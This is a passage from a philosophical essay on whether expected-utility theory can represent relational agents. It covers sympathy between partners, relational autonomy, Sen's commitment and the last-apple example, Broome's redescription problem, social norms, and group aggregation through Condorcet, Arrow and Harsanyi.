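Even a very devoted couple, whose weights are both 1, has preferences and can choose a restaurant. The equations fail because they let each person's happiness grow in proportion to the other's without limit, which no one's does, and because they make each person respond to the other's total happiness, including the part that comes from love. If Anna responds only to how much Ben enjoys his food, there is no feedback, and she can give his enjoyment any weight.

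### What sympathy leaves out

Ray and Vohra also prove a theorem about people who affect one another only through their utilities, whether they love or hate each other. They assume that any set of actions produces exactly one set of utilities, that the feedback stays within bounds, and that both conditions still hold when we fix some people's utilities. They call this "coherence", but it has nothing to do with the axioms of expected utility. They also assume that small changes in one person's utility never make another's jump. Under these assumptions, whenever each person is doing the best she can given what the others do, nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

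The theorem fails when the feedback is too strong. In an example Bergstrom constructed for Ray and Vohra, Hatfield and McCoy each have a utility equal to their own enjoyment of whiskey minus twice the other's utility. The equations have one solution, in which each man loses a third of a unit of utility for every unit of whiskey he drinks and gains two thirds for every unit the other drinks. So neither drinks, although each would be better off if both did.

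Most situations in game theory don't meet the theorem's conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither confessed. Ray and Vohra show that we can rewrite this as a case in which each suspect responds only to the other's utility, but then either the feedback between the utilities is not well behaved or the utilities are discontinuous. They take this to show that the rewritten version misdescribes the suspects, who care about what their partner does rather than how happy it makes him.

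People in relationships often care about more than each other's happiness. A wife may mind that her husband lied to her even if the lie made both of them happier, and a father may want his daughter to finish her degree even though she would enjoy leaving. Their utility functions can include whether he lied and whether she finishes, so the wife and the father remain expected-utility agents. The equations for Anna and Ben describe only sympathy, so they are not the theory's full account of relationships. Amartya Sen's notion of commitment, on which people may act against their own welfare, raises a different problem about roles and promises.

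They also start from private values. Anna values her own share before she thinks about Ben, and her concern for him comes afterwards. Jamison describes such base payoffs as the utilities of "thoughtless players" who have not yet noticed that anyone else exists. Some philosophers doubt that a person always has such wants independently of her relationships.

### Causal and constitutive relationships

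Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several such views in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). They use "relational autonomy" for a family of accounts of autonomy (the capacity to govern one's own life) that all hold that people are socially embedded and develop their identities within relationships. Writers in this literature disagree about whether this dependence on relationships is causal or constitutive.

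On the causal view, people need others to become and remain autonomous. A child learns to talk, plan and trust her own judgment from the adults who raise her, and an abusive partner can later destroy that trust. A decision theorist can accept this view because it concerns how an agent acquires her abilities and preferences.

Constitutive views come in two easily confused kinds, one about the self and the other about autonomy. Suppose the mother's son grows up and moves abroad. If being his mother made her the agent she was, we might have to say that this agent no longer exists. That is hard to believe if taken literally. She remembers turning down the job, has the same mortgage, and must still keep the promises she made.

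A more plausible version is that motherhood shapes the point of view from which she decides. Christine Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which someone values herself, such as being a parent or a citizen. Being his mother then determines which options she considers at all, and excludes leaving him behind, rather than being one consideration she weighs against a salary.

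A utility function could give that option a very low number, but the continuity axiom would still require her to accept some risk of it. Suppose she ranks a wonderful new life with her son above her present life, and her present life above abandoning him. By continuity, some lottery between the wonderful life and abandoning him is exactly as good as her present life. This is less monstrous than it sounds, because the chance of abandoning him could be one in a billion, and parents accept small risks of terrible outcomes whenever they drive a child to a party. If she refuses every such lottery, however small the risk, she violates continuity and no ordinary utility function represents her. But the axiom excludes her because some of her values are absolute, and a solitary fanatic could have absolute values too.

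Marina Oshana defends the other kind of constitutive view, on which autonomy consists partly in one's social position. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), she describes a woman who gives up an independent life as a doctor for a religious role that requires complete subservience. The woman has thought about the role and embraces it sincerely, but Oshana holds that she is not autonomous, because other people now control how she lives. John Christman objects that such a theory denies autonomy to anyone who sincerely values an obedient life, and so builds an ideal of how to live into the definition of autonomy.

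Expected utility can't settle this dispute about autonomy, because two women might have exactly the same preferences, and so the same utility function, while only one of them is free to leave. But Oshana's claim is about autonomy, not about agency in the sense that the representation theorems concern, since the woman in her example still has beliefs and wants and acts on them.

### The separative self

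Feminist critics of economics have made a more direct attack. In *Feminist Critiques of the Separative Model of Self*, the sociologists England and Kilbourne (1990) identify four assumptions in neoclassical economics: that people are selfish, that no one can compare different people's utilities, that tastes come from outside the model and never change, and that individuals are rational. They apply to these assumptions the feminist critique of a "separative" self, one closed to other people's feelings and influence. If people had so little empathy, it would be natural to think them selfish and to doubt that they could judge whether a meal means more to a hungry stranger than to themselves.

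Only some of this criticism applies to expected-utility theory itself. The axioms allow unselfish preferences, and nothing in the theorems rules out comparing people's utilities on other grounds, such as the empathy England and Kilbourne have in mind. The axioms are meant to capture rationality, so objecting to that assumption means objecting to the whole theory. The assumption about tastes is the most relevant here. Preferences that satisfy the axioms at one moment may have come from anywhere and may change the next day. But an expected-utility agent has one fixed utility function, and relationships are among the main things that change what people want.

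In *The Separative Self*, England also argues that economists' assumptions about the family as an economic unit are biased towards a male point of view. Economists who expect selfishness in the market expect altruism at home, she says, and overlook the power that one family member may have over another. In the Rotten Kid theorem, for example, the mother keeps her son in line by controlling the money, and a husband who wanted an obedient wife could do the same just as effectively.

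The history of the subject gives another reason to be careful about who counts as a full agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999) begins with Simone de Beauvoir's remark that man is the Subject and woman the Other, and recounts how law and custom denied women a self of their own. An older version of the article describes a related stereotype, in which a man follows a long-range plan for his life while unpredictable demands at home make a woman's plans fall apart. If agency required coherence, someone might conclude that the woman was less of an agent.

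The conclusion would be mistaken even on the theory's own terms. A mother who goes to work when her child is well and stays home when the child is ill has the same preferences throughout. She has one plan that covers both cases (a single act, in Savage's sense), but an observer who leaves the child's health out of the description will think she keeps changing her mind.

### Becoming a person through others

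Ubuntu means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and people often explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Philosophers have drawn quite different theories from this idea and from similar ones elsewhere in Africa.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984) that human beings become persons gradually. On his account, a newborn is not yet fully a person but becomes one as she passes through the community's rites, takes on obligations and matures morally, and she can fail. Menkiti also thought that the community comes first in explaining what a person is, because individuals come to know themselves as persons only by belonging to it. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye found this too extreme and replied that relationships only partly constitute a person, because people can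 step back from their community's values and reject some of them.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher working in South Africa, turned the idea into a theory of right action in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007). An act is right if it promotes harmony and reduces discord. Harmony combines identity (thinking of oneself and others as "we" and pursuing shared ends) with solidarity (caring about others and helping them for their own sake). In later work, Metz bases human dignity on the capacity for such relationships, so a hermit who has never joined in communal life would have full dignity on his view but would have achieved little personhood on Menkiti's.

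Metz's theory is about which relationships separate people should value, and it doesn't require anyone to be constituted by a community. A utility function can include those relationships among its outcomes. The equations for Anna and Ben represent goodwill, which is only part of what Metz means by harmony. Harmony also involves thinking of oneself and others as "we", and an anonymous donor can have goodwill towards a stranger without doing that.

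Menkiti's theory, which looks like a more serious rival, is about personhood rather than agency. A selfish young man who ignores his obligations may know exactly what he wants and pursue it consistently. That makes him an agent by almost any definition, but Menkiti argues that it isn't enough to make him a person. The theory does bear on expected utility, because it explains individuals by their community rather than the reverse. If Menkiti is right, we can't explain a community's values by adding up its members' prior wants, because they had no settled wants before the community shaped them. This is compatible with the representation theorems, which start from existing preferences, but it is a problem for anyone who treats those preferences as the foundation of everything social.

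### Preferences shaped by domination

Martha Nussbaum describes a woman named Jayamma in *Women and Human Development* (2000). For decades Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Men could move up to the better-paid work of moulding bricks, but women could not. Jayamma didn't think this was wrong, or spend time wishing it were different.

Decision theory helps here because it separates what someone wants from what she believes she can get. Suppose that Jayamma's present job has utility 0 for her, the moulding job 1, and dismissal for complaining −0.5. Then she should complain only if she thinks her chance of getting the moulding job is above one in three. If she puts it at one in ten, complaining has an expected utility of −0.35, so she should keep quiet even though she would love to be promoted. Alternatively, she may have stopped wanting the moulding job, so that it too has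 utility 0, and then she would keep quiet however good her chances were. We could find out which is true by offering her the job with no risk attached.

If she turned it down, her utility function would not show why. It would be the same whether years of discrimination had led her to prefer carrying bricks or she simply liked the walk. For many purposes this is a serious omission. An economist who measures people's well-being by how far their preferences are satisfied would have to conclude that the kiln's rules did her no harm. But that conclusion also depends on the claim that satisfying someone's preferences is what is good for her, which is not among the axioms.

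The expected-utility model describes Jayamma's choices well, so it does not exclude her as an agent. It would be a mistake to conclude that her preferences are not really hers because discrimination shaped them, and that other people may therefore disregard them.

### "Whatever you want"

Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) describes a character called the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to another city when his work requires it. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She might well be unable to say what she wants independently of him.

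A utility function for Hill's deferential wife is easy to write down, because she prefers whatever her husband prefers. If he switches from Italian food to Thai, her preferences appear to change overnight, but we can describe her better as having one constant desire, that he get what he wants. The function is simple and predicts her behaviour well. But it doesn't represent what troubled Hill, which is that she fails to see that her own interests matter as much as her husband's.

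The equations don't determine the utilities when the deference is mutual. Suppose that Anna and Ben are choosing where to eat, and each wants only what the other wants. Their private values are then 0 and their weights are 1, so the equations are U_A = U_B and U_B = U_A. These hold whenever the two utilities are equal, whatever the number. Jamison finds a similar result when he tries defining each player's utility as an average of her own utility and the other's, instead of an average of her own payoff and the other's utility. The original payoffs can then drop out of the equations.

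Couples like this do eventually have dinner. Perhaps Ben had a slight craving for noodles after all, and then his private value was not quite 0. Or perhaps they talk about it until the Thai restaurant appeals to both of them, although neither had wanted it before. In that case the preference arises between them, and Anna would be right to say that she has no answer apart from Ben. Once the conversation is over, however, each of them ranks the restaurants, and a utility function can represent either ranking. (Whether it would be better to treat the two of them as a team that asks "what should we do?" is a separate question.)

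A harder problem arises if Anna has to decide whether to leave Ben. Completeness requires her to rank a life with him against a life without him, but if all her wants involve him, she may have no ranking to decide by. This might never matter if the choice never came up. When it does, she can't simply wait to discover what she wants, because leaving may change it.

L. A. Paul raised this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014), mainly about becoming a parent. Suppose Anna does have a view, and gives staying a utility of 6 and leaving a utility of 2. If she stays, her utilities will remain the same. If she leaves, she will come to value her new life at 10. She should stay according to her present utility function, but if she left, she would be glad she had. Expected-utility theory does not specify which function she should use.

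In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of how she values each option now and how she would value it after choosing it. Staying scores 6 whatever the weights are. Leaving scores more than 6 only if her later outlook counts for more than her present one. This makes the choice calculable, but it requires a way to set the weights and a common scale for two points of view that may differ as much as those of two people. Pettigrew shows that expected-utility reasoning can accommodate an agent whose relationships change who she is if it adds judgements that neither of her utility functions contains.

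### Taking preferences as given

Decision theorists usually reply that the theory takes preferences as given. It concerns what an agent should choose based on her beliefs and wants, and other disciplines can investigate where those came from. Jamison observes that game theorists have generally left the origin of preferences outside their field, but he considers this a limitation and tries to reduce it.

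The answer mostly rebuts the charge that the model excludes relational agents. A calculation can take preferences as given even when they depend on other people. The mother's love for her son, the doctor's obedience and Jayamma's resignation all depend on relationships, but each can still yield a ranking that satisfies the axioms. The theory can therefore represent these agents without explaining how they came to be who they are.

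The answer fails when there is no single set of preferences to take as given. Suppose Anna must choose between a life with Ben and one without him, and she can't rank the two or her ranking depends on which she chooses. Her relationship with Ben has caused this lack of a single set of preferences, but the theory captures only the lack, not its cause, and would treat a bachelor torn between two careers the same way.

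How much this matters depends on whether coherence is what makes something an agent. If it were, Anna would be less of an agent the more her life was bound up with Ben's, because more of her preferences would be missing. On the looser definition, the missing preferences count very little against her, because what she cares about, even if much of it is Ben, still predicts most of what she does.

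## Acting from norms, roles and commitments

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is a concern for someone else that directly affects one's own welfare. If Anna is fond of Ben, for example, giving him the larger share of a meal may leave her happier than keeping it. Commitment can lead a person to help others or keep a promise even when she expects another available option to be better for her. A man who is made ill by news of torture feels sympathy, while one who feels no worse for hearing it, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, has a commitment.

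Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. A polite boy tells his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large apple. The polite boy protests. His friend asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The friend replies that the polite boy has nothing to complain about, because he got the small apple. The friend would be right if the polite boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, since his friend's pleasure in the large one would then have made up for missing it. But the polite boy's anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one only because it was the decent thing to do.

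According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), Sen's critique of rational choice theory depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A utility function can easily include self-interest and sympathy, but whether it can include commitment depends on what we mean by a preference. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes acting from commitment as choosing something that leads to an outcome we don't subjectively prefer. But if a preference is an overall ranking that counts everything a person cares about, then a boy who takes the smaller of two apples out of commitment does prefer to take it, and he violates no axiom.

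So Sen's distinction is mainly a problem for economists who use one ranking to represent both what people choose and what is good for them. Elizabeth Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, observes that they also base their account of rationality on it. The representation theorems need only the ranking, but another of Sen's examples challenges the ranking itself.

### The last apple

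Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who takes an apple from the basket when two remain. When only one remains, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one.

These choices violate a requirement that economists call condition α. If someone chooses an option from a set, she must also choose it from any smaller part of that set that contains it (or at least count it among the best there). The guest takes an apple when she could have had another one or nothing, but takes nothing when the other apple is gone. Condition α isn't one of the four axioms, but anyone who always picks the top option in a fixed ranking satisfies it.

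With two apples in the basket, the guest's choice implies that u(apple) is at least as great as u(nothing). With one apple, it implies that u(nothing) is greater than u(apple), so no utility function fits both choices. No utility function fits the choices in Allais's case either, but only because of how people treat probabilities. The guest faces no uncertainty, and her choices still don't fit even a simple ranking of apples and nothing.

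Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much. Researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices often assume "Boltzmann rationality", in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected utility. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, this model satisfies a version of the same consistency requirement, in that adding an option doesn't change the relative chances of the others. Suppose that when there are two apples, the guest is nine times as likely to take a particular one as to take nothing. The model then predicts that when only that apple is left, she will take it nine times out of ten.

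Sen has another example that looks similar but is easier to handle. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain his choices by separating what he chooses from what he gets, since "tea" may mean tea in an ordinary house or tea in a house where people take cocaine. If these have utilities of 10 and 0 for him, and staying at home has a utility of 5, he should go as long as he thinks the house is more likely than not to be ordinary. Once he is offered cocaine, he knows that the house isn't ordinary, so he stays at home because his beliefs have changed, even though his utilities are the same.

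A second apple makes it polite for the guest to take one. She learns nothing of this kind from it, so the model must include politeness somehow to represent her choices.

One way is to redescribe the outcomes. We might give taking an apple a utility of 2 when another is left in the basket, taking nothing a utility of 1, and taking the last apple a utility of 0. The guest then takes an apple when there are two and takes nothing when there is only one, and she still has an ordinary utility function.

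Bossert and Suzumura offer an alternative that leaves the apples as they are. The guest always ranks an apple above nothing, but she also has a list of options that she may not choose from particular menus. The list includes the apple when the only alternative is nothing. She picks the highest-ranked option that isn't barred. Bossert and Suzumura prove that we can explain someone's choices this way if and only if they meet a modified consistency condition. Suppose x is a permitted option on a menu and, for each permitted option there, one of her choices shows that she considers x at least as good. She must then be willing to choose x from that menu. If the list is empty, this is the ordinary theory of choice.

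The two repairs can give different results when manners conflict with something else. If the guest is so hungry that any apple is worth 2 more to her, the redescribed last apple then has a utility of 2, and she takes it. If her list bars it, she doesn't, however hungry she is. The repairs also differ when she can't see into the basket. With the original utilities, she should reach in as long as the chance that only one apple is left is below one half. The list doesn't settle what she should do unless it has an entry for baskets she can't see into. Redescription therefore suits rules that people weigh against other things, as most of us do with table manners, while the list is better suited to rules that people won't consider breaking.

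### When are two outcomes different?

Redescribing the options can make almost anyone's preferences consistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses the philosopher John Broome's argument about this in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences form a cycle, like the professor's preferences about his contracts.

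Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If these are different outcomes, he has four options rather than three, and his preferences no longer form a cycle:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when he could have gone to Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
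| Home, when he could have gone mountaineering | 0 |

Maurice's excuse is plausible, but a poor one would have worked too. If we describe every outcome partly by what else was on offer, none of his choices can conflict with another, much as any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. The list of barred options has the same weakness. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on what it may contain, so it could bar everything except what Maurice chose, and then any choices would pass.

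Broome calls this the "emptiness problem" and responds by limiting redescription. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. (Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between those that don't differ in this way.) Maurice is consistent if fear of looking like a coward is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Otherwise, the two are the same outcome and he has violated transitivity.

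Broome's rule is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that rationality is only a matter of consistency. On that view, which Mamou calls moderate Humeanism, people can rationally want anything, as long as their wants fit together. But the rule requires us to decide which wants are reasonable before we can say whether they fit together.

Mamou describes the philosopher James Dreier's attempt to avoid this by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference. Maurice is irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, but not if he chose mountaineering because the alternative was staying at home. To find out, we can ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He can never face this choice, but if he prefers to stay at home, the context must matter to him. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She loves mountaineering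 more than staying at home, and Rome more than mountaineering, but she is homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She fails the test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home in either context, but her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could test every such comparison, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much of people and still wouldn't explain which differences matter to them.

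The two approaches can also give different results in the dinner-table case. Imagine a man who has never heard that taking the last apple is rude. He leaves an apple when it is the only one but takes one when there are two, simply because he is confused. He is consistent under Broome's rule, because it would be reasonable to care whether an apple is the last one, but inconsistent under Dreier's, because he doesn't care about that himself.

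Both Broome's rule and Dreier's require information that isn't in the axioms. To apply Broome's rule to the guest, we have to know that leaving the last apple is good manners. If custom required guests to finish whatever the host put out, the same behaviour would need another explanation. To apply Dreier's, we have to know what she cares about, which she probably learned to care about from her parents. Sen similarly concluded in 1993 that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking outside them, for instance to the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

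Expected-utility theory applies to the guest as well as to anyone, once we know what she takes the outcomes to be. It can still show that she is inconsistent if she takes the last apple on Monday and leaves it on Tuesday for no reason she accepts. But what she takes the outcomes to be depends partly on social norms, so we have to draw on those norms before we can apply the theory. A defender who says that the theory accommodates norms should admit how much it relies on them.

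### Who is choosing?

Anderson thinks that norms enter even earlier, because a person must settle who is acting before any principle of choice applies to her. The instruction to satisfy one's own preferences makes sense for someone acting as a private individual, but a member of a family, a jury or a trade union who is acting as such has to ask what reasons she has in that capacity.

Suppose a street has agreed not to water its gardens during a drought. As a private gardener, a resident can see that one extra bucket will save her roses and make no difference to the reservoir. As one of the residents, she asks what all of them could do, and they can't all use an extra bucket. According to *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016), by Herlinde Pauer-Studer, Anderson replaces the maximisation of expected utility with a principle of universalisation, and makes that principle the defining element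 of our practical identities. This gives commitment a rationale. The resident who lets her roses die isn't irrationally defying her own preferences, because her private ones weren't relevant.

A decision theorist will say that the resident simply has a preference for keeping the agreement. The example of a juror shows what this reply can explain and what it leaves out. Suppose she thinks that convicting an innocent man is *c* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. To minimise expected harm, she should convict if she puts the probability of guilt above *c*/(*c* + 1). When discussing a case in the news with friends, she might set *c* at 4 and call the man guilty if she thinks the probability is over 80 per cent. In the jury room she must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. If we take that to mean 99 per cent, her *c* has risen to 99, so up to this point her role has changed only her utilities.

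Now suppose she has read in a newspaper that the defendant confessed, and the judge has told the jury to ignore it. The evidence in court makes her 90 per cent sure that he is guilty, and the confession makes her 99.9 per cent sure. Her role requires her to acquit. She would do so if *c* were above 999, but then she would also acquit a man when the evidence in court made her 99.5 per cent sure of his guilt. No single value of *c* works for both defendants, because being a juror means setting aside some of what she believes. We can solve this by adding "convicting because of a newspaper" to the outcomes and giving it a very low utility, but that copies part of the law of evidence into her utility function.

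Anderson's claim is stronger than this. If the juror's role supplies the ranking she should use, she can't choose the role by consulting that ranking. But people do choose between roles. If the hospital rings during the trial because her son has had an accident, she has to decide whether to act as a juror or as a mother, and she will probably leave. It is hard to see how she could decide this reasonably without some point of view that takes in both roles. A decision theorist could call that point of view her utility function. Anderson's defender could answer that recognising which role has priority is different from weighing outcomes, and the juror's experience may support him, since she is unlikely to do any weighing. But the case suggests that neither role by itself settles what she should do.

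Pauer-Studer argues that Sen's criticism of rational choice theory doesn't commit him to as strong a notion of practical identity as Anderson's. This seems right, because one can accept that promises and roles give people reasons to act against their own interests without accepting that a principle of universalisation makes them who they are. Anyone who holds the stronger view must also explain how bad identities can be criticised. A gangster may know what someone in his position does to informers, and if identity comes before every principle of choice, there is no principle by which to criticise his. Universalisation might supply one if principles had to hold for everyone, but not if they had to hold only among gangsters.

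### What someone like me does

The computer scientist Joel Leibo and his colleagues also start from the agent's identity, but they model how people decide rather than set a standard of rationality. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the agent's basic question is what someone like it does in a situation like this. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen had earlier called this the logic of appropriateness and contrasted it with a logic of consequences, in which people compare the results of different actions.

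This model can account for the guest's behavior. A basket with one apple and a basket with two are different situations, and she knows what guests do in each. She doesn't need to rank taking an apple against taking nothing, so her choices don't violate any such ranking.

This account is a rival to maximising expected utility if both are meant to describe what goes on in people's heads. The guest classifies her situation and does the usual thing, without scoring any outcomes. But some utility function always fits her behaviour, so the two don't conflict if the expected-utility model is only meant to fit what she does. It is more useful to compare what the two models predict when something changes.

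Suppose the host mentions that she is about to throw the leftover fruit away. A guest who left the last apple so that somebody else could have it will now take it, but one who left it because that's what guests do may well still leave it. The models also differ in situations that have no customs yet. Someone who compares consequences can still work out what to do, while someone who relies on custom has to find a familiar situation that seems similar, and two people may pick different ones. Most people probably do some of each, so either model is unlikely to predict everything they do.

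Asking what people like oneself do can also be a way to maximise expected utility. A driver in Leeds who keeps to the left because other drivers there do is making much the safest choice, without having to calculate anything. Where customs have developed because they work, following them may do better than calculating, which takes time and can go wrong. But some customs outlast their usefulness, and others never benefited the people who follow them. At Jayamma's kiln, for example, following custom meant that women carried bricks.

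The relationship can run the other way too, with expected utility serving appropriateness. Consider a visitor at a dinner abroad who wants only to behave properly. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she should finish her food and a 30 per cent chance that an empty plate insults the host. If she asks which is more likely to be proper, she will finish. But suppose that leaving food when she should have finished it is a small lapse, which we can score as −1, and that the insult would be serious, at −5. Finishing has an expected score of −1.5 and leaving some food has one of −0.7, so she should leave some. A theory of appropriateness needs some way to deal with uncertainty about the norms themselves, and expected utility provides one. (In practice she would watch what the other guests do, which is also what someone like her does.)

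### Sanctions and reputation

Many economists would say that people follow norms because others punish those who don't, an explanation that doesn't appeal to identity or commitment. On this view, the guest leaves the last apple because she wants to be invited again. If the apple is worth 1 to her and future invitations are worth 20, she should take it only if the chance that doing so ends the invitations is less than one in twenty.

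People can punish each other without a court or a police force. Suppose two neighbours each need to borrow the other's ladder once a month. Borrowing is worth 3 and lending, which is a nuisance, is worth −1, so each gains 2 a month if they both lend. If one of them borrowed this month and refused to lend, he would gain 3, but neither would ever lend again. Let *d* be the chance each month that they will still be neighbours the next. If both keep lending, each can expect to gain 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, or 2/(1 − *d*), which is at least 3 whenever *d* is at least one third. Two selfish people with a reasonable chance of remaining neighbours can therefore keep up a norm of lending, although each would rather borrow without lending.

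This is the best reply to Sen and Anderson because it makes predictions that could be false. Neighbours should be more helpful than people who are about to move away. Manners should slip when nobody is looking, and norms should weaken when breaking them becomes harder to detect. Much of this is familiar from ordinary life. The explanation also avoids the emptiness problem, as long as we can check the payoffs independently, as we can with invitations and the use of a ladder.

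It works less well for the juror. Nobody can tell whether the newspaper report influenced her vote, so she need not fear punishment if it did. If she ignores the report anyway, the economist can add guilt to the payoffs. But she would feel guilty only because she already accepts that jurors should ignore such reports, so guilt can't fully explain why she accepts it.

If the juror ignores the confession only to avoid feeling guilty, she should accept a pill that would remove the guilt and have no other effects, and then convict. A conscientious juror would refuse the pill. An economist can still represent her refusal by giving a low utility to convicting on evidence she was told to ignore, however she would feel afterwards. She then maximises expected utility, but she cares about the rule itself, which is what Sen meant by commitment.

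## Can a group satisfy the expected-utility axioms?

A family, court or company would need its own ranking of options to be an expected-utility agent. People usually expect a group's ranking to reflect what its members want, and the obvious way to produce such a ranking is to vote.

Suppose that Ruth, Sam and Tess are planning a holiday together.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
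|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Sam | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Tess | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Two of the three prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, and two prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Each of the friends may satisfy all the axioms, but as a group they are as open to a money pump as the professor with his three contracts. If they vote between two places and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose where they go.

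Cycles may be rare. If each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen. But an agent that satisfies the axioms never has cyclic preferences, so a group that relies on majority voting can't be sure of satisfying them.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule that avoids the problem has another. He considered rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rule should produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever the members' rankings are. It should rank one option above another when every member does. And its ranking of any two options should depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator, whose preferences the group adopts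 whatever the others think.

For example, the friends could give each place two points for a first choice and one for a second. All three places then get three points. Now suppose Sam starts to rank Amsterdam below Cardiff. Cardiff moves up to four points while Bangkok stays on three, although nobody has changed which of those two they prefer.

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options, so the result is the same whether Sam mildly dislikes Cardiff or dreads it. Dietrich notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) that this approach also ignores uncertainty. Preferences over lotteries contain more information than these rankings.

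### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi took a fixed set of people and asked what a group made up of them would have to be like. He assumed that every member satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and that the group does too. They all face the same lotteries, so nobody disagrees about the probabilities. He also assumed a form of the Pareto condition, on which the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions (plus a constant, which makes no difference to its choices):

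U_G = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose Ruth and Sam are deciding how to spend an evening. Staying in is worth 0 to both. A walk is worth 1 to Ruth and 0 to Sam, a concert is worth 0 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, and a film is worth 0.4 to each. As a group, they give the walk a utility of 3, the concert 2 and staying in 0.

A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the walk, a 40 per cent chance of the concert and a 20 per cent chance of staying in has an expected utility of 0.4 for Ruth and 0.4 for Sam. Both are indifferent between this lottery and the film, so the group must be too. An expected-utility group values the lottery at 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, so it must also value the film at 2. That is three times Ruth's utility plus twice Sam's, and similar reasoning gives the same formula for any other way they could spend the evening.

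A condition about indifference alone allows a member's weight to be zero or negative. Dietrich explains that no weight can be negative if the group must find one option at least as good as another whenever every member does. If the group must also strictly prefer that option when at least one member does, all the weights are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Since the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, Ruth's weight of 3 doesn't mean that she counts for more than Sam. One convention is to scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up, a rule that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) associates with work by Brandl. But then someone who barely cares which option the group picks has as much influence as someone whose life depends on it.

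The converse also holds. If we multiply each member's utility by any positive weight and rank options by the total, the group satisfies the axioms and the Pareto condition. So people who are expected-utility agents and agree about probabilities can always form a group that is one too. Condorcet's cycle can't occur in such a group, because the totals are numbers and numbers can't be ranked in a cycle. But the group has to give up majority rule, since one friend who dreads Cardiff may outweigh two who slightly prefer it.

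A group may care about who gets what, even if each member cares only about their own share. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, an imagined argument about whether markets are agents, applies this to trade. A market might have preferences over how peppers and mushrooms are distributed among Alice, Bob and the other traders, rather than over the goods themselves. An observer who counted only the peppers could wrongly think the market was inconsistent.

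### Fairness and the coin toss

Suppose Alice and Bob want the same indivisible cake, and they form a group that gives their utilities equal weight. For the group, giving the cake to Alice is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to either of them outright. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better, because it gives both of them a fair chance.

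One answer is to redescribe the outcomes, as we did for the guest and the last apple. Bob getting the cake after a fair toss might be a better outcome than him getting it through favouritism. But this answer conflicts with the Pareto condition if Alice and Bob care only about how much cake they eat. Neither of them minds whether Bob got the cake by a fair toss or by favouritism, so the group can't mind either. In Harsanyi's framework, a group can value fairness only if at least one of its members does.

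Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses a similar case to argue that merging into an expected-utility agent is a poor way to form a group. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, each person's utility is the number of cakes they get, and the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving her everything scores 5.1 and an even split scores 5, so she gets all ten. If Bob's weight is larger, he gets them all. With equal weights every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent, and the slightest advantage to either person would decide who gets everything.

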